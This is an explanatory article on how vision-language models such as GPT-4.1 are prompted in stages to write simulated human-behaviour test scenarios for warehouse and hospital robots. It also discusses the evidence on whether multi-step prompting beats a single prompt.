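# Using vision-language models to generate safety test scenarios for robots

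## What is a robot test scenario, and why have a vision-language model write it?

A mobile robot is carrying a load down a warehouse aisle. Near the end of the aisle, a worker steps out from behind the last shelf. Before the robot goes to a customer, its manufacturer needs to know whether it will keep a safe distance from the worker. A simulator can test this cheaply and without anyone getting hurt, but someone has to decide where the simulated worker stands, when the worker steps out and what happens next. Since late 2024, several research groups have given that job to a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text.

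A test scenario specifies the place, the task of the robot under test, and what the people and objects around it do during one test. The tester examines how the robot behaves with its navigation software. A requirement is a stated property the robot must have. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Model-Based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*, describe RVSG, a VLM-based testing system they developed with the Spanish manufacturer PAL Robotics. The company's first requirement was that the robot keep far enough from other objects to avoid collisions.

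That requirement contains no number, so engineers must restate it in metres before they can check it. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) make this point with almost the same example, for cars, in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*. For people on foot, possible figures come from proxemics, the study of personal space. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, give 0.45 m for "intimate" distance and 1.2 m for "personal" distance. They also call proxemics controversial and expect the right distance to vary. A delivery robot should arguably stay further from people than a guide robot, and any robot may have to come closer in a narrow corridor. A tester therefore has to write down where the robot was and what it was doing, as well as the required distance.

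Francis and colleagues list the encounter in the aisle as "blind corner" in a catalogue of common encounters. They propose a standard card for describing each one, with entries for the layout, the robot's task, the intended human behaviour and the ways the robot can fail. In *Composable and executable scenarios for simulation-based testing of mobile robots*, Ortega, Parra and colleagues (2024) arrived at a similar list from interviews with 14 experts in indoor robot navigation: the system under test, the testing objective, the scenery and the mission. Their list includes people under scenery, as moving elements that developers add late, if at all. The VLM-based systems instead take the building as given and have the model work out what the people do.

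### From a sentence to exact values

Menzel and colleagues distinguish three levels of scenario. A functional scenario is a description in words. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range, sometimes with a probability distribution or a condition relating two parameters. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter. *SceML* (2021), which presents a graphical tool for modelling traffic scenarios, gives an example. In the functional scenario, a car turns right at an intersection while a bicycle crosses the street. The logical scenario gives ranges of 2.5 to 3.5 m for the lane width, 1.0 to 2.0 m/s for the car's speed and 0.8 to 1.2 m/s for the bicycle's speed. One concrete scenario has a lane of 3.0 m, a car at 1.3 m/s and a bicycle at 1.0 m/s.

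Only concrete scenarios can be run as tests, and there are a great many of them. In steps of a tenth, the three ranges above give 11 × 11 × 5 = 605 combinations. A fourth parameter with twenty possible values, such as the bicycle's starting point, would raise that to 12,100. In the warehouse, the parameters would include the width of the aisle and, for the worker and every other person in the building, a starting point, a walking speed and the moment of stepping out.

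Random sampling and optimisation both work at the middle level, where they draw values from the ranges. RVSG skips this level. Its model writes a description in words and then picks exact waypoints, the points on the map that each simulated person is to pass through. The tester doesn't have to set ranges, but without them there is no stated range for measuring how much of the possible variation the tests covered.

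Even exact waypoints don't set the timing of an encounter. The robot's own software decides how fast it drives, so the scenario writer cannot fix when it will reach the end of the aisle. If a worker steps out five seconds early, the scenario tests nothing. Marpally, Goyal and Soh (2024) found this timing critical in *SocRATES*, an earlier VLM-based system from the National University of Singapore, and added a program that adjusts the simulated people's movements to the robot's position.

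### How the robot finds its way

Mobile robots of this kind typically divide navigation between two algorithms. A global planner computes a route to the destination on a map of the whole building. A local planner, also called a controller, follows that route using a smaller, constantly updated map of the robot's surroundings. It projects the robot's motion a short way ahead and sends the wheels a command that is feasible given the latest sensor readings. The *Navigation Servers* page of the Nav2 documentation describes this division. Nav2 is an open-source navigation system built on ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, and PAL's robot uses it for both tasks.

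In *The Marathon 2*, Macenski, Martín and colleagues (2020) introduced Nav2 and ran it on two robots for a total of 37.4 miles through busy parts of a university campus. Nav2's parts are coordinated by a behaviour tree, a branching structure of conditions and actions that a program repeatedly runs through from the root. A sequence node runs its branches in order, and a fallback node moves on to the next branch when one fails. In the campus configuration, the tree called the global planner once a second. If planning or control failed, it cleared old obstacles from the map. If that did not help, it had the robot spin in place and finally wait for whatever was in the way to move. According to *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers* (2023), a survey of navigation software for ROS 2, user studies increasingly favour behaviour trees over the older hierarchical state machines.

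In the aisle, the local planner has to handle nearly everything. The stored map contains the shelves but not the worker, and a laser scanner cannot measure through a shelf, even on a robot like PAL's, whose two scanners together cover 360 degrees. Macenski and colleagues had in mind professional robots that move faster than 2 m/s near people. At 2 m/s, a robot covers the 1.2 m of personal distance in 0.6 seconds, which is less than the interval between two calls to the global planner. Their controller treated a person only as occupied space, though a developer can add a detector that tracks moving objects. The robot may hit the worker, brake violently, or spin and wait in the aisle, and a tester may care about any of these.

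### Simulating the warehouse and the people in it

RVSG and SocRATES both use Gazebo, Nav2 and HuNavSim. Gazebo simulates the physical world. It computes how bodies move and collide, renders the scene, and generates laser scanner and camera readings, with optional noise. Wu and colleagues used Gazebo Classic 11, a version from 2020 that Gazebo's developers no longer support. Nav2 uses the sensor readings to drive the robot, much as it would drive a real one. HuNavSim moves the simulated people by receiving each person's current state at every step of the simulation and returning the next one.

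Pérez-Higueras, Otero and colleagues (2023), in *HuNavSim*, based the walking on the social force model, which Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár published in 1995. The model treats a pedestrian as a particle under several forces. In its basic form, the acceleration of a person with velocity $\mathbf{v}$ is

$$\frac{d\mathbf{v}}{dt} = \frac{v_0\,\mathbf{e} - \mathbf{v}}{\tau} + \sum_j \mathbf{f}_j + \sum_w \mathbf{f}_w$$

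Here $v_0$ is the person's preferred speed, $\mathbf{e}$ is the direction of the goal, and $\tau$ is the time the person takes to adjust. Each $\mathbf{f}_j$ is a push away from another person, and each $\mathbf{f}_w$ is a push away from a wall or object. The first term pulls the person towards the goal, and the others steer them around nearby people, walls and objects.

The robot affects people through these forces, in a way that depends on which of six reactions the tester assigns. A "regular" person avoids the robot as if it were another pedestrian, and an "impassive" person avoids it as if it were an obstacle. A "scared" person gets an extra push away from the robot and a lower top speed. The other three reactions interrupt the walk. A "surprised" person stops and turns to the robot, a "curious" person approaches it slowly and by default loses interest after 30 seconds, and a "threatening"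 person keeps stepping into its path for 40 seconds. Behaviour trees switch between these behaviours, as they do in Nav2.

The force model alone gives every pedestrian the same habits. In *HuNavSim 2.0*, Escudero-Jiménez, Pérez-Higueras and colleagues (2025) describe this as a general weakness of crowd models, since real people differ, particularly around robots. Their version can draw each person's force parameters from normal distributions, and it adds many more actions and conditions for the trees. In their warehouse example, one worker inspects some stock, notices the robot, walks up and looks at it for a while, then goes on to three more stops. When a second worker looks back at the first, they start a conversation, and then the first says "follow me" and leads the other out.

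All of these behaviors are still limited to walking, standing, looking and talking. Pérez-Higueras and colleagues put very realistic body movement outside the scope of their simulator, which determines only each person's position and the direction they face. Marpally and colleagues therefore tell their model that pedestrians can navigate but cannot handle objects. A worker who lifts a box in the written description only goes to a shelf and stops there in the simulation, so the robot's test leaves out some of the detail a VLM can contribute about life in a warehouse.

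### Who should write the scenario?

Pérez-Higueras and colleagues point out that testing with real people instead of in simulation is expensive, is hard to repeat outside tightly limited set-ups, and puts participants at risk, mainly in the early stages of development. Wu and colleagues add that it is impractical to ask people to behave in one particular way. A volunteer who has agreed to step out in front of a robot also no longer behaves as the unsuspecting worker in the aisle would. Robots that run for long periods among the public do meet unusual behaviour, but even the advocates whose views Francis and colleagues report concede that such field studies are expensive and suit software that is already reliable.

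An engineer can write scenarios for simulation by hand, using a tool such as HuNavSim 2.0's graphical panel. For each person in the scene, the engineer sets limits on movement, chooses a reaction, adjusts or accepts the force parameters, places a marker on the map, then picks and assigns goals. This is manageable for one blind corner but tedious for several hundred. Some of Ortega and colleagues' interviewees had given up on simulation altogether, and one of them said it usually "required too much effort". However, the interviewees mainly found it slow to build the three-dimensional scenery, and neither RVSG nor SocRATES removes that work, since both start from a finished simulated building.

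A program can instead draw the values at random, which takes almost no effort per scenario. Most of these scenarios will be uninformative, for example because the worker is at the far end of the building when the robot passes. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026), which describes a system from the University of York, explains that random sampling works poorly when many parameters interact. For example, an obstacle in a given spot may cause a hazard only if other obstacles are also in particular spots.

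Search-based testing looks for such combinations directly. An optimisation algorithm generates scenarios, keeps those that come closest to causing a failure, and varies them. Hodge and colleagues object that evolutionary versions need extensive configuration and rely on random mutation. They also object that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to make the robot fail, needs very long training and a carefully specified reward. But they cite an evolutionary method that found failures which manual and random testing often missed.

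Wu and colleagues make a different criticism, that search algorithms have difficulty producing human behaviour that fits the place. In a warehouse, for example, people lift and sort packages and go back and forth to the shelves. The difficulty comes from the objective function that search needs, which measures how badly the robot violated the requirement in a run. If the function is the distance to the nearest person, a worker who repeatedly marches at the robot scores very well, whether or not any real worker would do so. An engineer could add rules to forbid this, but would then have to write down what counts as sensible behaviour in a warehouse, and again for a hospital.

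The reason to use a VLM is that it may already have this knowledge. Wu and colleagues "conjecture" that such models are "naturally well-suited to analyze textual requirements" and good at interpreting and constructing scenarios, citing their performance on commonsense reasoning in other tasks. Marpally and colleagues likewise rely on the model's common sense and understanding of context, so a user can type "a quiet old-age home" as the setting and leave the details to the model. The hypothesis is that a VLM can read a building map and a sentence stating the requirement, supply what people plausibly do in such a place, and combine these into a scenario in which the robot is likely to fail.

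Any one of these parts could be false even if the others are true. A model might describe warehouse work well but misread the map and send a simulated worker through a shelf. Or it might get both right and produce only harmless scenes. This last failure seems the most serious, because the most plausible scenes tend to be the easiest for the robot. Its developers are most likely to have prepared for what people usually do in warehouses, and a model that has learned what is usual may well propose the same behaviour. To be useful for testing, the model has to find behaviour that a real worker could easily show but that the robot handles badly.

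## How does a model turn a floor plan and a requirement into a test?

RVSG does this in two stages. The tester completes the first stage once per building, turning a picture of the simulated floor into a labelled map, a grid of named points and a written description. The second stage runs for every requirement and every route. The model writes what the people in the building do, the simulator runs the result, and the model uses the outcome to revise its work. Wu and colleagues posted their paper on the system in August 2025 and revised it in March 2026. It is in the industry track of ICSE 2026, a large software engineering conference.

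### Preparing the map

RVSG starts from a top-down image of the simulated world. Someone draws a box around each area and names it, for example "packing desk". Wu and colleagues recommend doing this by hand, although a program could do it. The same labels will work for other robots in the same building and for repeat tests after a software update, so automation saves little work and may introduce wrong labels. The names don't have to follow a standard, because the model only has to interpret them.

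RVSG uses the labelled map to make a second image with a grid of evenly spaced points. Rows have letters and columns have numbers, so "E15" is the point in row E and column 15. The grid leaves out any point that a shelf or another object blocks, and the remaining points are the waypoints. The model names a waypoint and a program can look up its position, so the model does not have to estimate positions in metres from a picture.

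The tester chooses the grid spacing. On a one-metre grid, the model cannot specify whether a person passes the robot at 0.5 m or 0.9 m, a difference that matters for a requirement about distance. A much finer grid would allow that precision but crowd the image with labels.

The model then describes the building in a conversation of three turns:

1. It receives the labelled map with instructions to analyse the layout, and it returns a detailed account of the areas and how they relate to each other.
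2. It receives the grid image, together with the labelled map again, and it describes the grid and where people and robots can move.
3. It receives a request to summarise both images in JSON, a text format that programs can read reliably.

A program extracts the two descriptions from the JSON and stores each with its image. A person then reads them and corrects any mistakes. This review matters because RVSG inserts the stored description into later prompts. If an uncorrected description listed a blocked passage as open, the model could route simulated workers through it in many scenarios.

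### Five steps and seven prompts

For the second stage, the tester supplies a requirement and the robot's planned route, both in free text. RVSG inserts them into prompt templates that Wu and colleagues wrote. The model then works through five steps: it describes a scenario, gives each person a task, turns the tasks into paths, checks the result and puts it into JSON. These steps take place in one conversation, so each answer builds on the earlier ones. The labelled map and the grid image remain available throughout.

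There are seven templates for the five steps, because two of the templates serve only for later rounds.

| Prompt | Step | What the model newly receives | What it returns | When RVSG uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scenario description | Description of the building, robot's route, requirement | A realistic scene in words | First scenario |
| 2 | Scenario description | Record of all earlier scenarios and their results | A different scene in words | Every later scenario |
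| 3 | High-level tasks | Instruction to divide the scene into tasks | Each person's workflow and the labelled areas it involves | Every new scenario |
| 4 | Low-level paths | Instruction to choose points from the grid | A sequence of waypoints for each person | Every new scenario |
| 5 | Tasks and paths together | Results of the last simulated run | Revised tasks and waypoints | Every feedback round |
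| 6 | Validity check and revision | Instruction to check the tasks and paths | The same tasks and paths, with any errors the model found corrected | Every new scenario and feedback round |
| 7 | JSON output | Instruction to format the result | The finished human configuration | Every new scenario and feedback round |

The human configuration consists of the tasks from Prompt 3 and the paths from Prompt 4. The tasks use the names on the labelled map and the paths use the points on the grid, so RVSG needs both images. In the validity check, the same model that wrote the configuration compares the workflow with the scene it described and looks for paths that nobody could walk.

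### A worked example

The building, the model's answers and all the numbers in the following example are invented to show how the steps fit together, and none of them come from RVSG's experiments.

```
    1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13 14 15 16
A   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  d  .
B   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
C   .  .  .  #  #  #  #  #  #  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
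D   .  .  .  #  #  #  #  #  #  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
E   .  .  .  #  #  #  #  #  #  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
F   x  s  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  e
G   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
H   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
I   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  l  l  l  l  l  l  .
```

#  shelf          d  packing desk     l  loading area
x  staff exit     s  robot's start    e  robot's destination
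```

The points are one metre apart. The robot has to drive 14 m along row F, from F2 to F16, and passes the front of the shelf on the way. Prompt 1 contains the route, the description of the building and PAL's collision requirement: "The robot must maintain a safe distance from other objects to prevent collisions."

The model describes a scenario in which a packer assembles an order and takes it to the loading area while a stock checker counts the goods on both sides of the shelf.

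In reply to Prompt 3, the model gives the packer and the stock checker high-level tasks. The packer carries a parcel from the packing desk to the loading area, and the stock checker counts the front of the shelf and then the back. The desk, the loading area and the shelf are all labelled areas.

**Low-level paths.** In reply to Prompt 4, the model gives the packer the path B15, I15 and the stock checker the path F7, B7.

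**Validity check.** Both of the stock checker's waypoints are free, but the straight line between them runs through the shelf. People in HuNavSim head straight for their next goal, so the stock checker would walk up to the shelf and could get stuck there. In reply to Prompt 6, the model corrects this by sending the stock checker around the end of the shelf through F10 and B10, though a real model might well miss the error.

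**JSON output.** The answer to Prompt 7 could look like this:

```
{
  "packer": {
    "task": "carry a parcel from the packing desk to the loading area",
    "waypoints": ["B15", "I15"]
  },
  "stock_checker": {
    "task": "count the stock on the front and back of the shelf",
    "waypoints": ["F7", "F10", "B10", "B7"]
  }
}
```

A program called the configuration decoder translates this file into simulated people. Pérez-Higueras and colleagues explain that HuNavSim requires the number of people and, for each person, a list of goals and a type of behaviour. Another program writes the people into the file from which Gazebo loads the world. In the example, both people have the "regular" behaviour.

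We can roughly estimate what happens in the run by assuming that the robot drives at a steady 0.5 m/s, the people walk at 1 m/s, and nobody swerves. The packer crosses row F after four seconds, when the robot is still 11 m away. The stock checker leaves before the robot arrives and is behind the shelf when it passes. The scenario is plausible and well formed, but it tests almost nothing because nobody comes within three metres of the robot during the 28-second run.

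### The feedback loop

After each run, RVSG computes the objective function for the requirement. For collision avoidance, this is the robot's distance to the nearest object, averaged over the run, so a lower number means a worse violation. If only the two people count as objects, the first configuration in the example scores 4.6 m.

RVSG uses this number and the data recorded during the run in Prompt 5 to get a new configuration under the same description. In the example, the packer still makes up an order and takes it to the loading area, but in a different sequence. The packer fetches an empty box from the loading area, takes it to the desk, picks the last item from the end of the shelf and then carries the order away. The new path is I15, B15, B10, F10, I10. The stock checker's path stays the same.

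The packer now reaches F10 after 16 seconds, at the same moment as the robot. The end of the shelf hides them from each other until a second or two before then. The model created this blind-corner encounter, which a tester would want, by changing the packer's task and path. It had no other way to correct the timing, since the human configuration contains only tasks and paths.

However, the score falls only from 4.6 to 4.3 m, because it averages over the whole run and the packer is close to the robot for only a few seconds. If the packer had kept the first, harmless path and the stock checker had stood at G7, in plain view and one metre to the side of the robot's path, the score would have fallen to 2.9 m. A model that goes by the score alone would conclude that people should linger along the route, although the blind corner is more dangerous. The recorded positions show the near-collision,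 so a model that reads them well could still recognise the danger.

In pseudocode, the feedback loop looks like this:

```
function improve(description, configuration):
    result = simulate(configuration)
    attempts = [(configuration, result)]
    repeat 4 times:
        configuration = ask model (Prompts 5, 6, 7) using
                        the conversation so far and result
        result = simulate(configuration)
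        add (configuration, result) to attempts
    return the attempt with the worst violation
```

Wu and colleagues chose four revisions after a pilot study, so each description produces five configurations. RVSG keeps the one with the worst violation. A revision that makes the scenario easier for the robot therefore wastes one simulated run but does not worsen the result.

The loop resembles an evolutionary search, but it works on one configuration at a time rather than a population. The model can base each change on background knowledge of warehouses and the results of the last run, instead of mutating the configuration at random. Four attempts are very few for a search, so the method depends on the model making good use of each one.

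### The memory loop

Feedback rounds never change the scenario's description, so the example will still be about a packer and a stock checker however often the model revises it. To get a new kind of encounter, RVSG begins a new scenario and replaces Prompt 1 with Prompt 2. Prompt 2 includes the scenario memory, which holds the description of every earlier scenario, its best configuration and the score. The model has to write a scenario that differs from these earlier ones.

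In the example, the memory now contains the scene with the packer and the stock checker, and the configuration that scored worst for the robot. The model then generates a new scene in which two colleagues finish their shift and walk side by side from the loading area to the staff exit. One follows the path I11, F11, F1 and the other follows I12, G12, G1. They meet the robot head-on near F6 after about eight seconds. The shelf is on the robot's left, and one of the workers is on its right. The robot has to stop, drive around both of them, or rely on them to make way.

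The feedback round changed when and where the packer crossed the robot's path. The memory round changes what the people are doing. In this case, instead of someone appearing suddenly at a corner, the robot faces a lack of space that it can plainly see. Changing the activity doesn't always change the robot's problem, since two scenes with very different descriptions can make it do much the same thing.

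```
memory = []
repeat until memory holds 10 scenarios:
    if memory is empty:
        description = ask model (Prompt 1)
    else:
        description = ask model (Prompt 2) using memory
    configuration = ask model (Prompts 3, 4, 6, 7)
    best = improve(description, configuration)
    add description, best configuration and its score to memory
```

Each scenario takes five prompts for the first configuration and three for each of the four revisions, for a total of 17 prompts and five simulated runs. A full set of ten scenarios takes 170 prompts and 50 runs. The model's input also grows with the set. For the tenth scenario, the memory contains nine descriptions with their configurations and scores.

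### The robot, the warehouse and the model

Wu and colleagues tested the TIAGo OMNI Base, a flat, wheeled platform for moving goods. PAL Robotics' *TIAGo OMNI Base* datasheet lists it as 50 by 72 cm and 31 cm high, with a payload of 100 kg and a top speed of 1.5 m/s. Its four mecanum wheels, which have small angled rollers around the rim, let it move sideways without turning. A worker carrying a box could easily overlook a robot this low, but HuNavSim's force model pushes a "regular" person away from the robot wherever that person is looking.

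The tests took place in a Gazebo world that Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, offers for testing warehouse robots. It contains several kinds of shelf, clusters of clutter, a desk, a pallet jack, buckets and bins. Wu and colleagues picked five routes that together cover the whole building. The first runs mostly through open space. The third passes very close to boxes and other obstacles, and the fourth passes close to shelves and boxes. The fifth is a straight line.

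When the model wrote scenarios without any feedback, the robot travelled between 8 and 14 m on average, depending on the route, and took 20 to 31 seconds. Its average speed was therefore less than a third of its top speed. Because the drives are so short, a simulated worker who sets off for the far side of the building at the wrong moment may not meet the robot before the run ends.

On each of the five routes, Wu and colleagues generated scenarios for three requirements from PAL: the robot has to avoid collisions, stay stable without losing control because of external forces or loads, and finish its task in a reasonable time. RVSG produced ten scenarios for each of the 15 combinations of route and requirement, or 150 finished scenarios from 750 simulated runs. For each combination, Wu and colleagues then reran the scenarios with the strongest and weakest violations another 30 times each,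 because the same scenario does not play out identically every time.

The model was GPT-4.1, with OpenAI's default settings. Its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is just over a million tokens, or pieces of words, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* page. Wu and colleagues mention this capacity among the model's strengths, and it leaves ample room for a growing scenario memory. GPT-4.1 has no reasoning step, so it starts answering immediately, whereas many newer models first work through the problem at length. RVSG's five steps partly make up for this by having the model write out its intermediate results.

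Anyone who wants to repeat the experiment with the same model, GPT-4.1, has little time left, because OpenAI will shut it down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI may keep older models running for some developers by special arrangement, but it recommends the newer gpt-6-luna as a replacement. The prompts will work with other models, but the results may differ because the choice of model could affect every step from reading the map to checking the paths.

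Wu and colleagues compared RVSG with a version that lacks the feedback and memory loops. They had also tried random search in a pilot study, but dropped it from the main experiment because RVSG did significantly better. The reduced version gets one configuration per description, whereas RVSG keeps the best of five. Picking the best of five would improve the score even if the model ignored the feedback.

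Second, the reduced version's collision counts, path lengths and diversity figures are identical under all three requirements, so Wu and colleagues evidently generated one set of scenarios per route and scored it against each requirement. RVSG generated a separate set for each requirement. If the reduced version's prompts did not name the requirement, that omission, rather than the lack of loops, could explain some of the difference between the two. A fairer test would give the reduced version the same requirement and five independent attempts per description, then keep the best attempt, as RVSG does.

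### What people still do

RVSG writes scenarios automatically, but people make most of the decisions around it. Experts on the robot and its surroundings supply the requirements. A tester labels the map, sets the grid spacing, corrects the description of the building, picks the routes and decides how many rounds to run. The tester also chooses the objective function, the formula that produces the score. The model receives the requirement as a sentence, and if the formula doesn't match it, as in the example with the packer, the feedback leads the model away from the requirement.

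People also have to check the results. Wu and colleagues reviewed a subset of the model's answers by hand. Their industrial partners confirmed that RVSG saves a lot of manual work, but still recommended that an expert briefly check the scenarios for hallucinations (details the model made up) and for whether they could happen. PAL is building robots that monitor their surroundings, plan a change in their own behaviour when something goes wrong, and check that the change is safe before making it. Wu and colleagues intend RVSG to supply situations that force such changes, along with critical cases for the safety check and for the robot's stored knowledge. An impossible scenario would be harmful there, because the robot might adapt to it.

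The timing of the expert's review also matters. Reading all 150 scenarios at the end is feasible, but by then an impossible configuration may have affected later ones. If a simulated worker gets very close to the robot by a route that no real person could take, the configuration will score very well, and RVSG will keep it and show it to the model as a reference for every later scenario in the set. A tester can prevent this by checking each scenario before it enters the memory, but must then be present while the system runs.

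## Does prompting in stages work better than asking once?

RVSG sends the model 17 prompts for every scenario it keeps. A tester could instead put the map, the route, the requirement and all the instructions into one prompt and ask for the finished human configuration. That would be faster and cheaper, with fewer steps at which errors could occur. Wu and colleagues did not test this approach; even their reduced version of RVSG kept the stages.

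SocRATES comes closer to an answer, because in December 2024 Marpally and colleagues compared it with a much simpler way of prompting the model. They used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so their success rates are a poor guide to what current models would achieve.

### The stages of SocRATES

The user draws a scene graph over the map, whereas RVSG uses a grid. The graph's nodes stand for places, and its edges connect them. Each edge has a type, such as "hallway" or "intersection". A path is a list of neighbouring nodes, so a program can detect a jump between two unconnected places and prompt the model again.

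The user then types in the social context, the robot's task and a description of the location, and can add a "rough scenario" for more detail. For a hospital test, Marpally and colleagues wrote that a lift opens, two people get out, and another is startled by the robot, keeps looking at it and stays inside. The model expands this into a precise description of the scene, how each person behaves and what the robot should do. The prompt includes handwritten examples, which clearly improved the answers.

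To generate the paths, the model receives the scene graph, the map image with the graph drawn on it, the description and more worked examples. It returns paths for the robot and all the people together, and names the node where the robot should meet each person. The program that controls the timing of each encounter relies on these meeting points.

The model then writes a behaviour tree for each person, using a separate prompt that lists the permitted nodes and explains the syntax. Marpally and colleagues added nodes for gestures, so a simulated worker can, for instance, wait until the robot signals. A program then converts the paths into coordinates and starts the simulation.

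### How often it worked

Marpally and colleagues judged the results by hand. They counted a scenario as a success if it would run in the simulator, suited the context and matched any rough scenario provided. They generated five scenarios ten times each in two locations with a rough scenario, and 20 scenarios in each location without one. The "naive" system received the same inputs but prompted the model directly for paths and behaviour.

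| System | Successes with a rough scenario | Successes without one |
|---|---|---|
| SocRATES | 73 of 100 (73%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Naive system | 30 of 100 (30%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

Both systems did better when the user gave them a rough scenario, even though they then had to meet an extra criterion. This is probably because the user had already done part of the work.

Most of SocRATES's failures came from behaviour trees in which the model chose the wrong nodes or put them in the wrong order. Others came from paths that were too short or did not fit the scene. In this test, Marpally and colleagues accepted the first answer with valid syntax. Normally a user can reject a path or request a change such as "Make the robot's path longer", and Marpally's team found that specific instructions could correct the path errors.

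A scenario needed about 15,000 tokens of input, at a cost of less than 30 cents. Generating a first draft took 43 seconds on average over 20 scenarios in one location. But when Marpally and colleagues made four particular scenarios to show to survey participants, each took ten minutes on average. The hardest was a group of warehouse employees, whom the model had placed in an unrealistic formation. It had also triggered some of their behaviour too early, so the researchers had to edit both the paths and the behaviour by hand.

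### What would isolate the stages?

The gap of 43 percentage points between SocRATES and the naive system is too large to be chance, but the stages may not have caused it. The naive system lacked the context-rich prompts and the error handling. If the missing context included the list of permitted tree nodes, the model would have had to guess their names however many prompts it got. Marpally and colleagues don't say whether the naive system prompted for paths and behaviour together or separately, so it may have had stages too. They credit the structured prompts and error handling for the improvement.

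An experiment on staging would compare three versions with the same model, map, examples, instructions, error checks and number of retries. The first would put all the instructions into a single prompt and have the model write out every intermediate result in one reply. The second would deliver the same text over several turns of one conversation. The third would start a new conversation for each stage and pass on only the latest result, to separate the effect of dividing the task from the effect of a long conversation history. The judges would not know which version had produced a scenario.

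Each version would need about 340 independent scenarios to detect a difference of ten percentage points around SocRATES's 73%, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. The model takes 43 seconds to write a scenario, so it could write enough for each version in about four hours. Judging more than a thousand scenarios by hand would take far longer, which may be why researchers in this small field have been slow to do it.

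Recent systems for testing self-driving cars leave the same gap. *Chat2Scenic* (2026) varied the contents of its prompts, such as examples and retrieved documents. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) divides the work between two models but does not compare them with a single model running in the same kind of loop.

Outside robotics, *Prompt Chaining in Practice* (Lazarev, 2025) came fairly close to the right design. It compared a three-stage chain with a single prompt for writing a digest of a month's research papers. The chain grouped the papers by theme, summarised each theme and assembled the digest, while the single prompt covered the whole task. The single prompt failed in three of six runs. The chain succeeded, but Lazarev ran it only once, and a chain that failed half the time would have had an even chance of passing. The instructions also differed. In two of its failures, the single prompt produced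 theme summaries with no overall analysis. The chain's last prompt called for those summaries in sequence, followed by a short conclusion, which was an easier target.

A much larger study from IBM, *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues, 2026), tested six models on writing IT workflows as JSON, in 2,784 runs. When the models wrote each workflow in one call, between 31.5% and 82.8% of the workflows had a valid structure, depending on the model. When they wrote the variables, main blocks and nested blocks separately, the range rose to between 74.1% and 97.8%. This is relevant to SocRATES because a behaviour tree is also a nested structure with strict rules. But the staged version also added an earlier planning step, more reference material and a program that repaired simple mistakes, which may explain some of the improvement. A valid structure also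 doesn't mean that the workflow did what the user wanted.

Stages can also make results worse. Prajapati and Mohite (2026), in *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, gave school maths problems to a small model with 7 billion parameters. It solved 75% of them when asked directly. When the work was split into five roles that passed JSON to each other, it solved 45%, because it often wrote malformed JSON and the next role received fragments. With plain text between the roles, it solved 82%, but a single prompt with different wording reached 85.4%. The choice of prompt therefore mattered more than the five stages, and the comparison in SocRATES has the same problem.

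### Staging with small local models

The York system, which Hodge and colleagues described in October 2026, runs entirely on a laptop. It uses two language models, Qwen3-Coder and Nemotron 3, which have 30 and 33 billion parameters. Both work only with text, so the system shows how a staged process runs on small models but not whether a model can read a map. Its scenarios are also simpler than RVSG's. A simulated robot in a circular room with no people has to visit numbered tiles along the wall in ascending order while avoiding stationary obstacles.

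The system works in a loop:

1. Qwen3-Coder receives descriptions of the environment, the robot, the requirements and the task. It drafts four scenarios in JSON, each with a layout of obstacles and tiles.
2. A program checks the format and repairs small slips, such as a missing bracket.
3. Nemotron 3 criticises each draft, and Qwen3-Coder revises it.
4. The program checks the format again and stores the scenario in a history.
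5. The simulator runs the scenario 50 times and returns a set of measurements.
6. A fixed rule decides whether to vary this scenario or seek a different one.

Under the rule, Qwen3-Coder writes a variation of the scenario if the robot completes the task in 45 or fewer of the 50 runs, hits obstacles more than 24 times in total, or visits fewer than 75% of the tiles on average. Otherwise, it reads descriptions of recent scenarios and has to introduce a difficulty that they don't contain. The York system therefore stops revising a scenario once the robot performs well in it, whereas RVSG makes a fixed number of revisions.

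Hodge and colleagues had to fit the stages to what small models can do. They request four scenarios at a time because larger batches led to errors in the JSON. The history in the prompt is a short queue of text descriptions that drops the oldest when a new one arrives. They also use ordinary code for the choice in step 6.

Hodge and colleagues tested the value of the context by removing parts of it from the prompts. Without the description of the environment, which limits the size of obstacles to between 1 and 3, the model produced obstacles of size 4. Without the description of the robot, it placed obstacles on the robot's starting point. They don't say how many scenarios the test included, so it shows that these errors occur but not how often. It's also unclear what they removed, because the rule about the starting point appears under the requirements in the paper's appendix, not in the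 description of the robot.

The result is unsurprising, since a model cannot follow a limit it was not given. It supports the suspicion that missing context explains much of the naive system's poor performance against SocRATES. It does not show whether the number of stages matters, and neither does York's main experiment, which compares the system only with random generators.

Even with the full context, some scenarios had more than the permitted ten obstacles. To prevent this, Hodge and colleagues recommend having the program count the obstacles rather than adding another step to the prompts, because reliability falls as steps accumulate.

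### The case against long conversations

If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and nothing corrects its errors, it gets all $t$ steps right with probability $p^t$. At 95% per step, that is 77% for five steps and 42% for RVSG's 17 prompts. The real figure could be higher because RVSG includes a check and because an error in one revision doesn't necessarily ruin the next.

It could also be worse, because $p$ may fall in later stages. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a deliberately easy task. The model had a list of words with a number for each, received one word per turn and had to keep a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns the chance that it had made no mistakes fell below half. The researchers then edited the conversation to include a chosen share of wrong totals. The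 more errors it contained, the more new errors the models made, including the larger ones. Models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, and removing the earlier turns helped the others.

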